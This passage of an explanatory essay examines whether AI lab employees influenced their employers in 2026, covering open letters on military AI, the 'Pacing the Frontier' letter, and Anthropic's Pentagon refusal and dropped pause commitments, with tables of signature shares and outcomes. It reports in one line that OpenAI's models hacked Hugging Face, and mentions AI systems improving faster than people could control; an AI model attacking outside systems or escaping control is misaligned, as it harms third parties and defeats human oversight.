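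The letter's signers were trying to solve a problem of trust between competitors. The Pentagon could tell each company that the other was about to give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes the signers' argument that this would work "only if none of us know where the others stand". If Google's leaders knew that OpenAI would refuse, they could refuse with less fear of losing the work.

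Just over 200 people had signed by the evening of Thursday 26 February, about four-fifths of them from Google. The Hans India later counted 871 signatures from Google and around 100 from OpenAI, or about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce and 2% of OpenAI's. Nolan gives a slightly lower total of nearly 900 for early March.

The letter failed in its main aim. It asked both companies to "continue to refuse", although Altman was already negotiating, and OpenAI signed a contract the next day. Google followed two months later. Employees knew where their colleagues at the other company stood, but this was much less useful than knowing what its executives would do. The signers also did not threaten to resign or stop work if their employers ignored them.

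Many OpenAI employees, including vice-presidents and department heads, signed another letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Altman also opposed the designation, so the signers were not challenging him. The letter did not persuade the Pentagon either.

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint letter came in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It lists 1,171 signers, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than people could control, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

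thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signers | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The OpenAI percentage is probably too low, because LinkedIn lists more people than the 8,000 the company planned to employ by the end of the year. If OpenAI had about 6,000 employees in July, almost 6% of them signed. The Google figure is also uncertain, because some signers may have worked outside DeepMind. The 199 signers would be only about 0.1% of all Alphabet staff.

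The signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

Such wide support is good evidence that people at the labs are worried, but it does little to show that staff can influence their employers. For that, staff would have to get a company to do something it would otherwise have avoided, and an executive who signs a request that matches company policy has not given way to anyone. In June, a month before the letter appeared, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from an option to slow or pause AI. Altman and Demis Hassabis had already called for an international watchdog.

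The request also went to the government, and would not affect the companies until the government acted. Even then, a limit that applied to every lab would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone. Signing was much safer for an employee than signing a demand that the company reject a contract. By the time of the Pentagon deal in February, only 96 OpenAI employees had signed against its terms, even though they could do so anonymously. More than three times as many signed the request in July. The subject was different and the company had grown, but the support of senior managers presumably also helped.

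Such a letter can still be useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who now proposes a slowdown can point to more than 1,000 colleagues who think the option should exist. But the letter did not protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn, who had been central to the campaign.

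The letter may also have contributed to the cautious steps labs took around the time of Jacob Coxon's resignation, but its effect is as hard to isolate as his.

### Whether staff influenced Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. No public evidence shows that staff opinion caused either decision.

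In the Pentagon dispute, there is no report that Anthropic's employees petitioned, threatened to resign or voted before Amodei refused. The people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" worked for Google and OpenAI. They were supporting a position Anthropic had already taken, so their letter is not evidence of how Anthropic reached it.

Even without an organised protest, Amodei may have considered how his staff would react. Anthropic recruits people partly for their commitment to its mission, and they had several other labs to choose from. If he expected many of them to leave over autonomous weapons, they had leverage without using it. But he would have made the same choice if he sincerely opposed the Pentagon's terms, and staff who trusted him would have had no reason to petition him.

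Fear of resignations alone is unlikely to explain why Anthropic refused the contract, because refusing was expensive. Suppose Anthropic had expected to lose $2 billion by refusing, and that each resignation in a mass departure would cost it $3 million, as in the earlier example. More than 660 people would have had to leave before accepting became more expensive. Anthropic would also have considered its reputation with customers and recruits. Refusing turned out to help with customers. Sensor Tower estimated that subscription revenue in the Claude app rose 28% the next day and another 25% the day after.

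Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments is a harder test of staff influence, because many employees had joined a company that promised to stop if necessary. There is no public record of a staff campaign for or against the change. Mrinank Sharma resigned the same month, but his letter gave no examples of what had troubled him. Coxon joined in May, after Anthropic had dropped the commitments, and the November statement criticising their removal came from an outside organisation.

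Some staff may have agreed with the decision. *Pacing the Frontier*, which about a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed five months later, describes intense competitive pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow" development. This is close to the usual argument against promising to pause alone. But an employee could also have signed because the company no longer had its own promise and they wanted the government to provide a substitute.

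### The cases compared

The percentages below are shares of total staff where possible. "Cost" means what the company gave up, or would have given up, by doing what the staff wanted.

| Case | Share of staff | Cost to the company | Other pressures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | 97% | Little, except to the directors | Investors, Microsoft and a pending share sale | Altman returned |
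| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | About 2% | Low for new wording, high for cancellation | Users, press and lawyers | OpenAI kept the contract but tightened the surveillance terms |
| Microsoft's Army headsets, 2019 | About 0.1% | Up to $479 million, and later orders | Few | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Under 1% | Some services to one customer | Press investigation and shareholders | Microsoft withdrew those services |
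| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Well under 1% | Low | Scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements | OpenAI published its policy, and lawmakers proposed similar protections |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | About 2% of OpenAI and 0.5% of Alphabet | Classified contracts and possible government retaliation | Pentagon demands and rival suppliers | Both companies signed |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | About 10% of Anthropic and 3% to 6% of OpenAI | None at first | Hugging Face attack and support from executives | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
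| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | No known staff campaign | Billions of dollars, by its own estimate | Pentagon threats to punish a refusal | Anthropic refused |
| Anthropic's pause commitments, 2026 | No known staff campaign | Possible delays while rivals continued | Competition | Anthropic dropped them |
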